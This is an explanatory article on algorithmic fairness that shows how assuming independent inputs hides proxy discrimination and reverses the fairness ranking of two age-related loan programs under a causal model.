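# Why fairness analyses that assume independent inputs can mislead when attributes are causally linked

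## Protected attributes, proxies and independent inputs

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. To check a decision rule, an analyst needs the rule and a description of the people who will face it. That description often treats age, race or sex as statistically independent of the rule's other inputs. In real populations they are usually related. For example, neighbourhood is correlated with race, and length of credit history is correlated with age. Ignoring such links can lead an analyst to conclude that a rule is fair when it burdens one group, and in one published case it results in two loan programs being ranked in the wrong order.

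Suppose a lender knows each applicant's age group, income, postal code and credit score. A decision program is any fixed rule that turns inputs like these into a decision, whether a person wrote it or software learned it from data. "Approve everyone with a score of 8 or more" is a decision program, and so is a neural network with millions of parameters. Age group is the protected attribute here, meaning a trait on which decisions should not wrongly depend. Race and sex are other common examples. Which traits deserve protection is a legal and moral choice that comes before any calculation. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the causal definition of fairness given below, assumes this choice has already been made.

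A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose software has no data on skin colour. The software learns from twenty years of records that people in one postal code often default. If that postal code correlates with racial origin, a bank that refuses to lend to its residents harms people of that origin. A proxy can also be a combination of inputs. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical group of people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987, 90% of whom have dark skin. Each of those facts might reveal little on its own. A company could search for such a combination deliberately, to hide discrimination, or its software could find one by accident.

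How much a proxy matters depends on who applies. A population model is a probability distribution that gives how common each combination of age, income, postal code and score is among the people on whom the lender uses the program. It may come from past applications, census tables or a guess. Approval rates and most other fairness measures are averages over this distribution, so a wrong population model can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about a program's fairness, even if the analyst understands the program perfectly.

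### Independence in a table of counts

Write G for the protected attribute and U for the other inputs. They are statistically independent when, for every group g and every value u,

Pr[U = u | G = g] = Pr[U = u].

The left side is the share of group g that has the value u, and the right side is the share of the whole population that has it. If the two shares are always equal, knowing someone's age group doesn't help you guess their postal code. The invented counts below describe two populations of 1,000 applicants, one where this holds and one where it doesn't.

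| Population and age | Higher-ranked postal codes | Lower-ranked postal codes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: under 60 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Independent: 60 and over | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Linked: under 60 | 240 | 360 | 600 |
| Linked: 60 and over | 260 | 140 | 400 |

In the independent population, half of each age group lives in the higher-ranked postal codes. In the linked population, 40% of the younger applicants and 65% of the older ones do. Both populations have 600 younger and 400 older applicants, with 500 people in each kind of postal code, so an analyst who has only separate tables of ages and postal codes cannot tell which population the lender serves.

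The independence assumption fills this gap by multiplying the separate probabilities: Pr[G = g, U = u] = Pr[G = g] × Pr[U = u]. Teuber and Beckert (2023) make this assumption in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, which adapts tools from computer security to check programs for fairness, though they acknowledge that it is "strong – if not too strong" for the purpose. Some other tools also assume that income, postal code and score are independent of one another.

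*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) measures how far an input departs from independence by dividing a value's frequency inside the protected group by its frequency outside. For the higher-ranked codes in the linked population, that ratio is 65% over 40%, or about 1.6; under independence it is 1 for every value. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, tests the most revealing value or range of an input rather than the average, because a flexible learned program can single out a small set of people even when the input reveals little overall.

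Independence is a poor assumption for credit data. A Federal Reserve study of three scoring models, summarised in the Daily Herald, found that younger people have lower scores on average, partly because their payment histories are shorter. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit-bureau records to census data and found large gaps in scores by race, class and hometown. The gaps appear by age 25 and persist through life.

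### Where a link comes from

The linked counts in the table could have arisen in three ways.

Age may influence where people live, for example when they retire, sell the family house and move to a quieter district. Race can also influence where people live. In a policing example from Kusner and colleagues, a resident's location depends on race because housing was historically segregated.

Age and postal code may also share a cause. Suppose a couple moved to a mining town during a boom. The move determined roughly when their child was born and which house the child later inherited, so the child's age and address are related although neither caused the other. Shared causes are a little contrived for age but easy to find for race, since a mother's race influences both her child's race and, where housing is segregated, the child's address. In such cases, Kusner and colleagues recommend treating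 the mother's race as a protected attribute too.

The link may also arise from how people were selected into the data. If a loan officer turns away everyone under 60 from a lower-ranked code in the table's independent population, the lender's files will hold 700 people. All 300 of those under 60 will live in higher-ranked codes, compared with half of the 400 older people. An analyst who builds a population model from these files will find a strong link between age and postal code that does not exist among applicants.

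If age influences address, changing someone's age could change their address, and therefore their credit score. But if the loan officer's selection created the link between age and address, changing the person's age would not change their address or affect their credit score that way.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

To reason about such changes, an analyst needs a causal model (in full, a structural causal model). This is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving the way that variable arises from its causes and from background variables, which are unobserved sources of variation that nothing else in the model influences. Teuber and Beckert wrote one for the lender:

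```
age group   := B1
income      := B2
postal code := B3 if age group ≥ 6, otherwise B4
score       := income + postal code
```

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. Age group counts decades, so 6 stands for people in their sixties, and postal code is a ranking of neighbourhoods. The background variables B1 and B2 take each whole number from 0 to 9 with equal probability, B3 each from −1 to 5, and B4 each from −3 to 3. Applicants aged 60 and over therefore live, on average, two ranks higher. Teuber and Beckert stress that the equations are only an example and that they do not claim such causal links exist. In their version the lender sees only the age group and the finished score, but here we assume it sees all four values.

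Drawing a causal model's background variables many times and running its equations produces a population, so every causal model contains a population model. In this model, postal code is a very uneven proxy for age. Codes from −1 to 3 are equally common in both age groups, and 40% of the people who live there are 60 or over, the same share as in the whole population. Everyone in codes 4 and 5 is 60 or over, and Sharma's test is meant to find pockets like this.

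An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing the third line with "postal code := 5" makes every applicant's score income plus 5 but changes nobody's age, so 40% are still 60 or over. Selecting the applicants who already live in code 5 is different, because it gives a pool in which everyone is 60 or over.

Data alone do not determine what an intervention would do. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (Salimi, Howe and Suciu, 2019) shows this with two procedures. In the first, a fair coin flip sets Z, X copies Z, and Y copies X. In the second, the flip sets Y, X copies Y, and Z copies X. The three values always agree in both procedures, so no number of records could distinguish the two. But if someone forces X to be 0, Y is always 0 in the first procedure and is still a fair coin flip in the second. The analyst therefore needs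 information from outside the data about which variables cause which.

A counterfactual concerns a particular person. For example, a lender that requires a score of 8 refuses an applicant in their fifties whose income of 3 and postal code of 2 give a score of 5. Would the lender have approved this person had they been in their sixties? Kusner and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, answer such questions in three steps.

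1. Infer the background variables from the facts. Here B1 is 5, B2 is 3 and B4 is 2. The facts reveal nothing about B3, since the equation for postal code did not use it.
2. Intervene on the protected attribute, replacing the first equation by "age group := 6".
3. Recompute everything else. Income stays at 3, but postal code now comes from B3, so the score is 3 + B3. It reaches 8 only if B3 is 5, which has a probability of one in seven.

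So the answer is "probably not, but possibly", since it depends on B3, a number no one could observe for this applicant. Salimi and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of individual counterfactuals, because data cannot in general determine them.

### Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. If D is the decision and D = 1 means approval, Pr[D = 1 | G = g] must be the same for every group g. Under the four equations, the lender's cut-off of 8 means it approves 40% of applicants aged 60 and over and about 21% of younger ones, so demographic parity fails. An analyst can check this from the approval rates in each group, without a causal model.

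Counterfactual fairness is a condition on individuals: a person's decision would have been the same had their protected attribute been different, with the effects on other inputs followed through. Since the model may leave some background variables uncertain, the formal definition compares probabilities. For every actual group g, alternative group g′, set of other inputs u and decision d,

Pr[D(G←g) = d | G = g, U = u] = Pr[D(G←g′) = d | G = g, U = u].

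D(G←g′) is the decision after an intervention that sets the attribute to g′. Both sides of the definition condition on the same facts about the person, which holds the background variables fixed. For the applicant in their fifties, the probability of approval is 0 on the left and 1/7 on the right, so the lender's program is not counterfactually fair.

A decision rule can satisfy one of these conditions and violate the other. A lender that approved only postal codes from −1 to 3 would accept five in seven applicants in each age group, which satisfies demographic parity. But an approved applicant in their fifties would have had a two-in-seven chance of refusal if they had been in their sixties, because the model would then have drawn a new postal code for them.

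Kusner and colleagues prove that a program is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or through other variables. Income is such a variable in the example, so a lender that used only income would be counterfactually fair. Some lenders would object to this demanding standard because a house in a good district is worth more as collateral. A variant called path-specific fairness can accommodate that objection, because it applies the counterfactual condition only to the causal paths judged objectionable.

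### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Anti-discrimination law drew a related distinction much earlier. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute, or on a proxy deliberately chosen to stand in for it. Disparate impact means that a rule neutral on its face produces unequal results between groups. The cut-off of 8 doesn't use the applicant's age, so it involves no disparate treatment unless the lender chose the score as a deliberate stand-in for age. Its approval rates of 40% and 21% are the kind of evidence that starts a disparate-impact case, but unequal results alone don't decide one. Under the long-standing American doctrine, a lender could defend the rule by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no alternative with less unequal results could meet as well.

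Disparate impact has lost much of its federal support in American credit law this year. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit discrimination based on traits including race, sex and age, and from 1977 its implementing regulation endorsed an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a neutral criterion now violates the Act only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected traits. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

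The change may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) announced a second suit on October 29, in which it represents the plaintiffs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Borrowers can also still bring impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under some state laws for other loans, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

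Unusually, these rules let a lender use age directly in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that the system does not count age against applicants who are 62 or over, as the CFPB specifies. A program that required a higher score from people in their late sixties would therefore be open to challenge as disparate treatment, whatever its effect on approval rates.

Teuber and Beckert acknowledge that their method covers only disparate treatment as long as they assume independence. The lender's cut-off shows why. If age and score were independent, a program that reads only the score would approve every age group at the same rate, and an analyst who assumed independence would report no disparity. When the analysis includes the link between age and score through postal code, older applicants are approved almost twice as often as younger ones.

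## What an analysis can prove when it assumes independence

An analyst can prove from the code that the program's output does not depend on age. To conclude that the lender's cut-off creates no disparity in approval rates, the analyst must also assume that age and score are independent among the applicants.

### Noninterference

Write P(g, u) for the decision that program P gives to a person in group g whose other inputs are u. The program satisfies noninterference if

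P(g1, u) = P(g2, u) for all groups g1 and g2 and every u.

The condition holds if changing only the protected attribute in the program's input never changes its output. A single decision can't reveal a violation, because finding one requires comparing two runs whose inputs differ only in that attribute.

The idea, called noninterference, comes from computer security. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines precisely what it means for one group of a computer's users not to affect what another group sees. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every possible history of commands, deleting the first group's commands would leave the second group's screens unchanged. According to SRI, the institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, this definition became a formal foundation for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.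 Security researchers still use it. For example, *Wanilla* (2025) checks noninterference in WebAssembly, a code format that web browsers run.

For a single program, the analyst labels each input as secret or public and requires that equal public inputs give equal public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. Some useful programs can't meet this standard. A login program, for example, has to reveal a little about the stored password, since rejecting a guess shows that the password is something else.

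*Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow* (Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk, 2022) argues that the same theory applies to fairness. An analyst who labels race or age as the secret and the decision as the public output can use existing security tools to look for disparate treatment.

However, Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded leaks in which a user infers unauthorised information, by logic or statistics, from information they are allowed to see. In lending, this is the problem of proxies, and noninterference does not prevent it.

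A program can read the protected attribute and still satisfy noninterference. Teuber and Beckert's *Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools* gives the example of a convoluted hiring program that subtracts multiples of 360 from an applicant's score, depending on gender and race, and later adds multiples of 360 back. If college rank c and experience e each run from 1 to 5, the final score is e × (c + e), whatever the applicant's gender or race. Teuber and Beckert report that KeY, an interactive theorem prover, can prove noninterference for this program. The proof can cover every possible hiring threshold, including one chosen by machine learning, but it depends on the range of the inputs. If c and e were both 20, applicants of one gender would score 800 and everyone else 440.

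### Religion and the German wage tax

Noninterference is most useful for questions about the code itself. German employers must deduct wage tax from their employees' pay, and the government publishes a Java program that calculates it. The program also calculates church tax, so one of its inputs is the employee's religious affiliation. Teuber and Beckert asked whether a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax as well.

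It would be hard to tell whether religious affiliation influences wage tax by reading the code or testing it. The program has about 1,500 lines in 26 methods that share and reuse the same variables. It has 35 inputs, and 21 of them can be any whole number, so nobody could try every combination. Teuber and Beckert instead used Joana, a tool that automatically traces how one value in a Java program could influence another. They analysed the official programs for 2015 to 2023 and found no route from religious affiliation to wage tax.

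The official flowcharts for 2026, *Programmablaufplan für die maschinelle Berechnung der vom Arbeitslohn einzubehaltenden Lohnsteuer* (2025), show how such an error might arise. Religious affiliation affects only the amount on which church tax is based. But the steps that calculate this amount overwrite two temporary variables that the wage-tax steps also use. This is harmless because the wage-tax steps assign new values to both variables before reading them. If a programmer left out one of those assignments, church members could pay a different wage tax from non-members with the same pay and circumstances.

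Joana's result holds whatever the makeup of the German population. Two employees who differ only in religion will owe the same wage tax, though Catholics and Muslims may pay different amounts on average if their incomes or tax categories differ.

### From the code to approval rates

A claim about averages needs a population model. If the protected attribute G is independent of the other inputs U, noninterference implies demographic parity. For the proof, let d be any decision, and let a(g, u) be 1 if P(g, u) = d and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all values of u.

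```
Pr[D = d | G = g1] = Σ a(g1, u) × Pr[U = u | G = g1]
                   = Σ a(g1, u) × Pr[U = u]            (independence)
                   = Σ a(g2, u) × Pr[U = u]            (noninterference)
```

Applying the first two lines to g2 shows that the final sum is also Pr[D = d | G = g2], so the two groups receive decision d at the same rate.

The second line fails in real populations because it replaces the distribution of inputs in group g1 with the distribution in the whole population. The proof in Teuber and Beckert's appendix makes this replacement without comment, starting from the probability that P(g1, U) = d, where U already has the distribution of the whole population. Their lemma states the independence assumption, but a reader who checked only the proof could miss where it is used.

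Without independence, an analyst can't go beyond the first line. In that line, if a program ignores the attribute, a group's approval rate is the share of the group whose other inputs the program accepts. Suppose a lender approves everyone in the higher-ranked postal codes and nobody else. In the independent population from the earlier table, it approves 50% of each age group. In the linked population, it approves 40% of applicants under 60 and 65% of those aged 60 and over. The same code satisfies noninterference in both cases.

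The 25-percentage-point gap is the largest that any fixed rule based only on these two kinds of postal code could produce in the linked population. The gap could be larger with a better proxy. If all older applicants lived in higher-ranked codes and all younger ones in lower-ranked codes, the same rule would approve every older applicant and no younger ones.

When an analysis assumes independent inputs, every program that ignores the protected attribute passes the demographic parity test. A program that uses postal codes for a sensible business reason passes, and so does one designed to use them to exclude a racial group by neighbourhood. Passing therefore provides no evidence about whether a program's inputs act as proxies for the protected attribute.

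Teuber and Beckert worry that software engineers will run a noninterference tool and put a fairness "seal" on their product without understanding or publishing the assumptions behind it. They recommend publishing all the assumptions with the result so that outsiders can check them. Independence is the most important assumption to check for a claim about approval rates.

A causal definition of fairness does not help if the analyst still ignores the links between inputs. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) uses the example of a man with a 60% chance of receiving a loan, where the question is whether his chance would have been the same had he been a woman. If nothing else about him depends on his gender, the analyst can find out by changing the gender in the input and rerunning the program. For a program with definite yes-or-no outputs, doing this for everyone is the same as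 checking noninterference.

That check is causal in a narrow sense, since it involves intervening on one of the program's inputs. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) proves a connection between information flow and causality. But intervening on a program input is different from intervening on a person's race or sex, which might also have changed their education, address and income.

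*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a small hiring program taken from FairSquare, an earlier tool for verifying the fairness of programs. The program uses only college rank and years of experience, so it satisfies noninterference with respect to ethnicity, meaning that changing an applicant's ethnicity alone never changes the decision. In the accompanying population model, however, some ethnicities make an applicant's college rank five places worse. When Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 applicants, changed each one's ethnicity and adjusted the college rank to match, the hiring decision changed for 2,250 of them, or 7.5%.

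### Equal approval rates with unequal treatment

Noninterference implies demographic parity under independence, but the converse is false. Suppose G and U are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or 2. A program accepts a person only when g = u:

| | u = 1 | u = 2 | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | accept | reject | 50% |
| Group 2 | reject | accept | 50% |

With u held fixed, changing anyone's protected attribute would reverse the program's decision. Demographic parity still holds exactly, so an auditor who looked only at acceptance rates would find nothing wrong.

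To measure differences of this kind, Teuber and Beckert define the fairness spread of a program with two possible decisions:

S = Σ Pr[U = u] × max (μ(g1, u) − μ(g2, u)).

Here μ(g, u) is the probability that a person in group g with other inputs u receives the favourable decision. For each u, the maximum over all pairs of groups is the gap in this probability between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. The sum averages these gaps over the population's values of u. If the program involves no randomness, μ is always 0 or 1, and S is the probability of drawing a u for which the decision depends on the group.

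In the example, μ(1, 1) = 1 and μ(2, 1) = 0, so the gap at u = 1 is 1. At u = 2 the two values are reversed, so the gap is again 1. Therefore S = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the highest possible value.

Under independence, S is at least as large as the difference in approval rates between any two groups. It can be much larger, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in approval rates but not in S. Another program from Teuber and Beckert is an example. Loan amounts run from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The program approves one gender only for loans of up to T, and everyone else only for loans above 10 − T. Both groups have an approval rate of T/10 for every whole number T from 0 to 10, so demographic parity always holds. But S is 0 when T is 0, 0.2 when T is 1, and 1 when T is 5, because one group can then get only loans of up to 5 and the other only loans above 5.

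Fairness spread derives from a security measure called conditional vulnerability, V, which is the probability that an attacker who sees the public input and the output guesses the secret correctly in one try. V on its own measures fairness poorly when one group is much larger than the other. If 98% of applicants belong to the majority, "majority" is usually the attacker's best guess whatever the program does. A program that approved half of the majority and rejected the entire minority would have the same V, 0.98, as one that approved half of each group.

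Teuber and Beckert avoid this by calculating V as if all groups were the same size. They prove that, under independence, S then equals the number of groups times V, minus 1. In the example where the program accepts only g = u, the attacker can always work out the group from u and the decision, so V = 1 and S = 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. If the program ignored the group, the attacker could only guess, so V would be ½ and S would be 0. Group sizes don't affect S, so discrimination against 10% of the population counts as much as discrimination against half of it.

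The formula also makes S practical to compute. If every u is equally likely and the program is not random, a tool can count the distinct pairs of u and decision that can occur, divide by the number of values of u and subtract 1. The example has four pairs and two values of u, so S = 4/2 − 1 = 1. Teuber and Beckert count the pairs with counterSharp, a tool that analyses C programs.

Fairness spread is no better than demographic parity at detecting proxies if the analyst assumes independence. For the lender that approves only higher-ranked postal codes, S is 0, because no applicant's decision would change if the lender changed only their age on the form. Applying the formula to the linked population would still give 0, despite the 25-point gap in approval rates. The formula uses how common each postal code is overall, not within each age group. For linked inputs, Teuber and Beckert replace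 U with the background variables of a causal model, which reverses their ranking of two loan programs.

### How an exception can break independence

Inputs that are independent in the whole population may not be independent within a part of it. Teuber and Beckert overlooked this in one of their results and later published a corrigendum.

The result concerned justified exceptions to equal treatment. For example, a lender might require a higher credit score from applicants close to retirement, on the grounds that they need to afford larger instalments to repay the loan before they stop working. To allow for such exceptions, Teuber and Beckert assigned each combination of group and other inputs to a category, R(g, u). They required equal treatment only where changing the group would leave the person in the same category:

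if R(g1, u) = R(g2, u), then P(g1, u) = P(g2, u).

Their Lemma 2 stated that if G and U were independent, a program that met this condition would satisfy demographic parity within each category. Marco Favier found a counterexample with two groups, A and B, in which U is either true or false. All four combinations of G and U are equally likely, so G and U are independent. In category 0 the program accepts people whose U is true, and in category 1 it accepts people whose U is false.

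| Group | U | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0 | accept |
| A | false | 1 | accept |
| B | true | 1 | reject |
| B | false | 0 | reject |

The program meets the condition trivially. Changing someone's group while keeping U the same always moves them to the other category, so the condition never requires equal treatment. Yet in both categories, the program accepts everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B.

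The original proof did not account for how selecting a category changes the distribution of the inputs. In the whole population, U is true for half of each group. Within category 0, U is true for everyone in group A and false for everyone in group B, so it identifies each person's group. The loan officer described earlier created a link between age and postal code in the same way, by turning people away on the basis of both.

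Categories based only on the group, or only on the other inputs, don't cause this problem, because selecting on one of two independent variables leaves them independent. The lender's retirement exception can cause it because it depends on both age and score. An earlier screening that used both can also cause it. Even if age and score are independent among all applicants, an analyst can't assume they are independent among those who passed.

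In the corrigendum, Teuber and Beckert tell readers to disregard Lemma 2 and the sections on exceptions that relied on the same reasoning. The error does not affect the proof that noninterference implies demographic parity under independence, or their results on fairness spread and causal models.

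## Two loan programs whose ranking reverses

Suppose the lender is choosing between two loan programs from Teuber and Beckert's paper. Both use the credit score, and one also uses age:

```
score-only program:
    approve if score ≥ 8

age-adjusted program:
    if age group ≥ 6:  approve if score ≥ 8
    otherwise:         approve if score ≥ 6
```

Age group is again measured in decades, so the age-adjusted program requires a score of at least 8 from applicants aged 60 and over and at least 6 from everyone else. The two programs differ only for applicants under 60 who score 6 or 7, whom the score-only program refuses and the age-adjusted program approves.

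Most people who read this code would probably think the age-adjusted program is the unfair one. It uses a protected attribute, and it approves a 59-year-old with a score of 7 but refuses a 60-year-old with the same score. The score-only program ignores age, so it satisfies noninterference. It also has the better fairness spread if age and score are independent, but the age-adjusted program does better on this measure under the causal model of age, income and postal code.

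### The ranking under independence

Teuber and Beckert began with ten age groups and scores from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely at every age. The score-only program has no gap between age groups at any score, so its fairness spread is 0. The age-adjusted program has a gap of 1 at scores 6 and 7 and none at the other eight, so its spread is 2/10, or 0.2.

Teuber and Beckert's counting tool, counterSharp, gave the same figures, based on 10 possible pairs of score and decision for the score-only program and 12 for the age-adjusted one. For comparison, they included a program that ignores the score, refuses one age group and approves everyone else. That program has 20 pairs and the maximum spread of 1.

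In another population, where 30% of people score 6 or 7 instead of 20%, the age-adjusted program's spread rose to 0.3. Under independence, its spread equals the share of people who score 6 or 7, while the score-only program's spread is 0 however the scores are distributed. So the age-adjusted program can't rank ahead in any independent population, and it ties only if nobody scores 6 or 7.

Approval rates give the same ranking. If scores from 1 to 10 are equally likely, the score-only program approves 30% of every age group. The age-adjusted program approves 30% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones.

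### The ranking when age affects the score

Teuber and Beckert then dropped the independence assumption. They supposed that the lender gets the score from another organisation, which they described in an August 2023 talk as an "external entity with questionable methodology".

The causal model consists of Teuber and Beckert's four illustrative equations, given earlier. Incomes run from 0 to 9 at every age, while postal codes run from −1 to 5 for applicants aged 60 and over and from −3 to 3 for younger ones. Scores therefore average 6.5 for older applicants and 4.5 for younger ones.

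A different age could mean a different postal code, and therefore a different score, so Teuber and Beckert hold the background variables fixed rather than the score. The calculation has three steps.

1. Draw an income and two postal codes, one that the applicant would have at 60 or over and one that they would have when younger.
2. Calculate the applicant's score at each age.
3. Give the loan program each age with its matching score, and check whether the two decisions differ.

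The fairness spread is the probability that the two decisions differ. Comparing one older and one younger age is enough, because the equations and the programs treat people in their thirties and people in their fifties, for example, the same way. The original formula still applies because age does not influence the background variables. In effect, the causal model becomes part of the program being analyzed, and the inputs to this larger program are independent of age.

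The 10 incomes and 7 × 7 pairs of postal codes make 490 equally likely cases. An applicant with an income of 6 needs a postal code of at least 2 to reach a score of 8. Four of the seven codes for older people are high enough (2, 3, 4 and 5), but only two of the seven for younger people are (2 and 3). Under the score-only program, this applicant would be successful only at the older age in 4 × 5 = 20 of the 49 pairs of codes and only at the younger age in 3 × 2 = 6, so the decisions differ in 26 pairs.

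Under the age-adjusted program, the same applicant needs a code of only 0 when younger, so four of the seven codes are high enough at either age. The decisions differ in 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 pairs. The table repeats this count for every income. The first three numeric columns show how many of the seven postal codes lead to approval, and the last two show how many of the 49 pairs lead to different decisions.

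| Income | Older, either program | Younger, score-only | Younger, age-adjusted | Different decisions, score-only | Different decisions, age-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 22 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 26 | 24 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 26 | 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
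| Total | 28 | 15 | 28 | 131 | 112 |

The fairness spread is 131/490, or 0.27, for the score-only program and 112/490, or 0.23, for the age-adjusted program, which is now the fairer of the two by this measure. Teuber and Beckert published the rounded spreads, which counterSharp calculated in under two seconds. The exact fractions come from the count in the table.

Teuber and Beckert illustrate the result with an applicant in their fifties. Under the score-only program, there is a 27% chance that the decision would have been different had the applicant been in their sixties. Under the age-adjusted program, the chance is 23%. Neither program is counterfactually fair, since that would require a spread of 0. The score-only program, which appeared perfectly fair when the inputs were assumed independent, now does worse than the program that uses age openly.

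### Why the order changes

The totals in the table are out of 70 equally likely combinations of income and postal code at each age. The score-only program uses the lender's earlier cut-off of 8, so it again approves 28/70 (40%) of older applicants and 15/70 (21%) of younger ones. The age-adjusted program approves 28/70 of each group.

The match is exact because the difference between the thresholds equals the advantage that older applicants get from their postal codes. Younger applicants' postal codes and scores have the same distributions as older applicants', but shifted down by two. Requiring two fewer points from younger applicants cancels this difference at every income level. The score-only program leaves the difference in place because it applies the same cut-off to everyone, even though the score already depends on age.

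Teuber and Beckert give the same explanation, that one program partially counteracts the unfair influence of age on the score. They name the score-only program, which must be a slip, since only the age-adjusted program corrects for age.

Even with an exact correction, the age-adjusted program still has a spread of 0.23 because the model draws the two postal codes separately. Someone might have a good address in their fifties and a poor one in their sixties, or the reverse, and no threshold based on age can correct for that. Fairness spread counts every such difference, whichever age it favours.

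The two programs look much less alike once the differences are separated by direction:

| | Approved only if older | Approved only if younger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only program | 111 | 20 | 131 |
| Age-adjusted program | 56 | 56 | 112 |

Under the score-only program, 111 of the differences favour being older and 20 favour being younger. The net difference of 91 cases out of 490 is the 19-point gap in approval rates. Under the age-adjusted program, the differences are equally likely to favour either age, so they cancel out in the approval rates.

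This is why the reversal looks small when measured by spread and large when measured by approval rates. The spreads differ by only 0.04. But when the inputs are causally linked rather than independent, the gap in approval rates rises from zero to 19 points for the score-only program and falls from 20 points to zero for the age-adjusted program.

### A control with the ages shuffled

The causal model linked age to score, but it also changed the overall distribution of scores, which now run from −3 to 14 instead of from 1 to 10. The new distribution, rather than the link, might therefore have caused the reversal.

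Shuffling the ages at random among the records of a large population drawn from the causal model separates the two. Each score is as common as before, and 40% of the applicants are still 60 or over, but age is now independent of score. The original independence analysis then applies to the shuffled population.

The score-only program's spread returns to 0. The age-adjusted program's spread is again the share of applicants who score 6 or 7. Before the shuffle, 14 of the 70 combinations for older applicants gave one of those scores, as did 13 of the 70 for younger applicants. The overall share is 0.4 × 14/70 + 0.6 × 13/70, or about 0.19. A different mix of ages would barely change the share, which must lie between 13/70 and 14/70.

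| Population | Program | Older approved | Younger approved | Fairness spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 10, no link | Score-only | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Scores 1 to 10, no link | Age-adjusted | 30% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Causal model | Score-only | 40% | 21% | 0.27 |
| Causal model | Age-adjusted | 40% | 40% | 0.23 |
| Causal model, ages shuffled | Score-only | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Causal model, ages shuffled | Age-adjusted | 29% | 48% | 0.19 |

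The shuffled population gives almost the same results as the original independent one, so the link between age and score causes the reversal. Teuber and Beckert do not report this control, but they get the same two spreads, 0 and 0.19, when they treat postal code as a permitted ground for the decision.

The last two rows also show how an analyst with accurate but separate tables of ages and scores could be misled. The analyst would expect the age-adjusted program to approve 48% of younger applicants and 29% of older ones, and might reject it as biased against older people. In the linked population, the program would approve 40% of each group.

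### How much depends on the numbers

Teuber and Beckert chose an adjustment of two points in a model where location is worth exactly two points. Repeating the count with other numbers shows how much the result depends on such choices. The table below varies the threshold for younger applicants and keeps the threshold for older applicants at 8, so the lender always approves 40% of older applicants under the causal model.

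| Threshold for younger applicants | Younger approved, causal model | Spread, scores 1 to 10 and no link | Spread, causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (score-only) | 21% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 6 (age-adjusted) | 40% | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.28 |

Every extra point of adjustment makes the program look less fair if the inputs are assumed independent, but under the causal model the first two points make it fairer and only further adjustment makes it less fair. A program that adjusts by one, two or three points is fairer than the score-only program, so the reversal does not require a perfect correction. A four-point adjustment overshoots by enough that the score-only program is slightly fairer.

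A small change in the main cut-off would not undo the reversal either. The slides from Teuber and Beckert's 2023 talk give the score-only rule as a score of more than 8, while the paper gives 8 or more. The stricter rule would have a spread of 117/490, or 0.24, so the published 0.27 must come from the paper's rule. The stricter rule's spread would still be larger than the age-adjusted program's, at 117 cases compared with 112.

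The direction of the link matters much more. Suppose younger people lived in the higher-ranked postal codes, with the two ranges swapped and everything else unchanged. The score-only program's spread would still be 0.27, by symmetry, but the program would approve 21% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones. The age-adjusted program would widen that gap, approving 21% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones, and its spread would be 197/490, or 0.40. In that population, an analyst who assumed independence would have ranked the programs correctly, but only by luck. To tell whether the ranking is wrong, the analyst therefore needs to know which group benefits from the link and by how much, not just that age and score are related.

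The ranking by fairness spread also depends on applicants' incomes. In the income-by-income table, the age-adjusted program produces more differences than the score-only program at incomes of 3, 4 and 5, and fewer at incomes of 6 and above. If the lender served only people with incomes from 0 to 5, the original ranking would return, with spreads of 43/294 (0.15) for the score-only program and 56/294 (0.19) for the age-adjusted program.

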